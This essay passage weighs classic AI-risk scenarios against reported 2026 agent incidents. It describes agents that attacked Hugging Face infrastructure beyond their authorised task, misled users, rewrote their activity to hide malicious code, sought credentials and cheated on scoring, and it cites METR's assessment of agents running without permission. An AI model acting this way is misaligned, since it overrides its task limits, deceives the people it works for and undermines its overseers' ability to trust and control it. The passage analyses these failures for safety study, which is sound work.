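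Summerfield and his co-authors, then working at the same institute, had called for better evidence a year earlier. The incident partly meets their concerns, because nobody had designed the exercise to tempt an AI into deceiving people, and AISI reported the number of runs in which nothing happened. However, it lacks a control condition. To test whether impossible tasks cause such behaviour, researchers could give some copies of a model a solvable task and others a broken version of it, then compare the two groups in a closed environment. The cause is still an open question, and The Decoder reports that METR has asked for investigations into how agents' motives arise from their training and use.

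METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 smaller cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, excluding tests meant to provoke such behaviour. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and misled someone about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs. METR picked 18 of the cases from its own evaluations because they were interesting, and most of the others come from reports by two companies, so the list is a better guide to what agents do than to how often they do it. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article on METR's work, reports that 16 percent of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating.

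METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considered whether agents inside AI companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to do so on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation hard to shut down. METR expected that within months these operations would become harder to stop. Companies volunteered for the assessment and could withdraw without public notice, which limits what we can infer from it about the industry.

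### Loosemore's networks

Loosemore preferred networks of weak constraints to logical machines. Today's leading models are neural networks, so he was right to expect more from networks.

He also expected a capable network to understand what people meant, and today's models usually do. Programmers in Tang and colleagues' records complained less often about agents misunderstanding them than about agents breaking constraints. In 44 percent of the misunderstandings, the programmer had left out something important. For example, one programmer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages, and the agent built a page that scrolled endlessly. A human colleague could easily have made that mistake, which is very different from mistaking a dopamine drip for a good life.

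But agents attacked Hugging Face even when they understood that this was outside the intended task. They often said so in the transcripts that METR scanned for this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." METR found no agent that decided the attack was part of its assignment. Some expressed ethical doubts, but these very rarely limited what they did.

This is evidence against Loosemore's expectation that such a network "would not do that". The relevant constraint was present, in that the agents could state it, but other considerations outweighed it. The commenter who argued with him in 2015 had predicted this kind of failure, using forced sterilisation as the example. Loosemore defended his view by arguing that thousands of constraints would have to fail independently. But hundreds of agents made much the same choice in July 2026, as we should expect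 when copies of a model share the faults of their training and can persuade one another.

Today's models differ from Loosemore's design in ways that might matter. His network keeps adjusting all its units until it settles. A language model passes signals through a fixed series of layers to produce each piece of text, and no step guarantees that every constraint has influenced the result. Developers also reward models for completing tasks and passing automatic tests, which can strengthen the drive to get a good score relative to everything else. Loosemore wanted a checking component with final authority over every plan, and nothing of that kind stopped the agents in July.

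Nobody has tried Loosemore's design, as a defender of his can point out. But the design would also need constraints of the right strength, and training had not given those to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The agents don't fit Loosemore's description of a dangerous machine either. They could doubt their own conclusions, since they debated hypotheses and dropped some when the evidence went against them. They also organised days of work around a false belief that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the answer, when OpenAI had installed no such check. Loosemore argued that a machine with serious blind spots would remain too incompetent to be dangerous, but these agents broke into a company despite their mistake. However, he was talking about machines that ignore evidence, and nobody had shown the agents that they were wrong.

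### The old scenarios beside the new failures

Neither incident much resembles the stories of the smiley faces, the jars or the drip. The AIs in those stories pursue a stand-in for human welfare, whereas the agents of 2026 were trying to finish an exercise. The closest of the old stories is the last step in Yudkowsky's chain of patches, where the AI rewires the programmers' brains. Most of the agents at OpenAI had a similar interest in what would judge them, which in their case was a piece of software.

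AISI's incident resembles Soares's example of Mickey Mouse and the broom in that the instructions left out things people cared about. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone because it had not been clear that they needed to be told. But the broom floods the room without knowing that Mickey would object. When someone publicly challenged the agent's malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which suggests that it could predict the objection.

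In 2008, Omohundro predicted that advanced AIs would break into other machines and gather resources whatever their goals, and 66 of METR's 100 agents showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials. He also predicted that they would resist being turned off, but several agents at OpenAI agreed to end their own runs early, or to risk ruining their own task, so that others could learn something about the scorer. Some of them had already concluded that they were unlikely to pass. An agent that cares only about its score has little reason to keep running once it has no chance of a good one, so their behavior is consistent with instrumental convergence, but not with a general drive to survive.

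Of the longer scenarios, the Sable story most closely resembles the behavior of the agents at OpenAI, particularly in the film version, where Sable runs as many separate copies and reasons in words. Unlike the book's Sable, the agents at OpenAI reasoned in text that investigators could read, so METR could count their motives. Sable also has aims that extend far beyond its task, whereas none of the seven reasons in METR's table was a wish to harm people or take permanent control of anything.

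Max Harms of MIRI had predicted that current models would seek power in small, local ways, and the interest in credentials fits that prediction. This is only a modest success, because he already knew of one such case. Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize also expected models to exploit the measures people use to judge them, but doubted that this would lead to extinction. The two sides disagree about what such agents will do when they are much more capable, which neither incident tests.

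Alexander Kruel asked what would happen at the stages between software that does what its users mean and a machine that understands them superbly and defies them. Tang and colleagues' records, which run from September 2024 to April 2026, give part of an answer. Programmers' complaints became less frequent overall, but broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of those that remained. Developers therefore seem to have reduced other kinds of failure faster than these two. Both may still have become less frequent, so the trend doesn't show that agents are becoming more disobedient.
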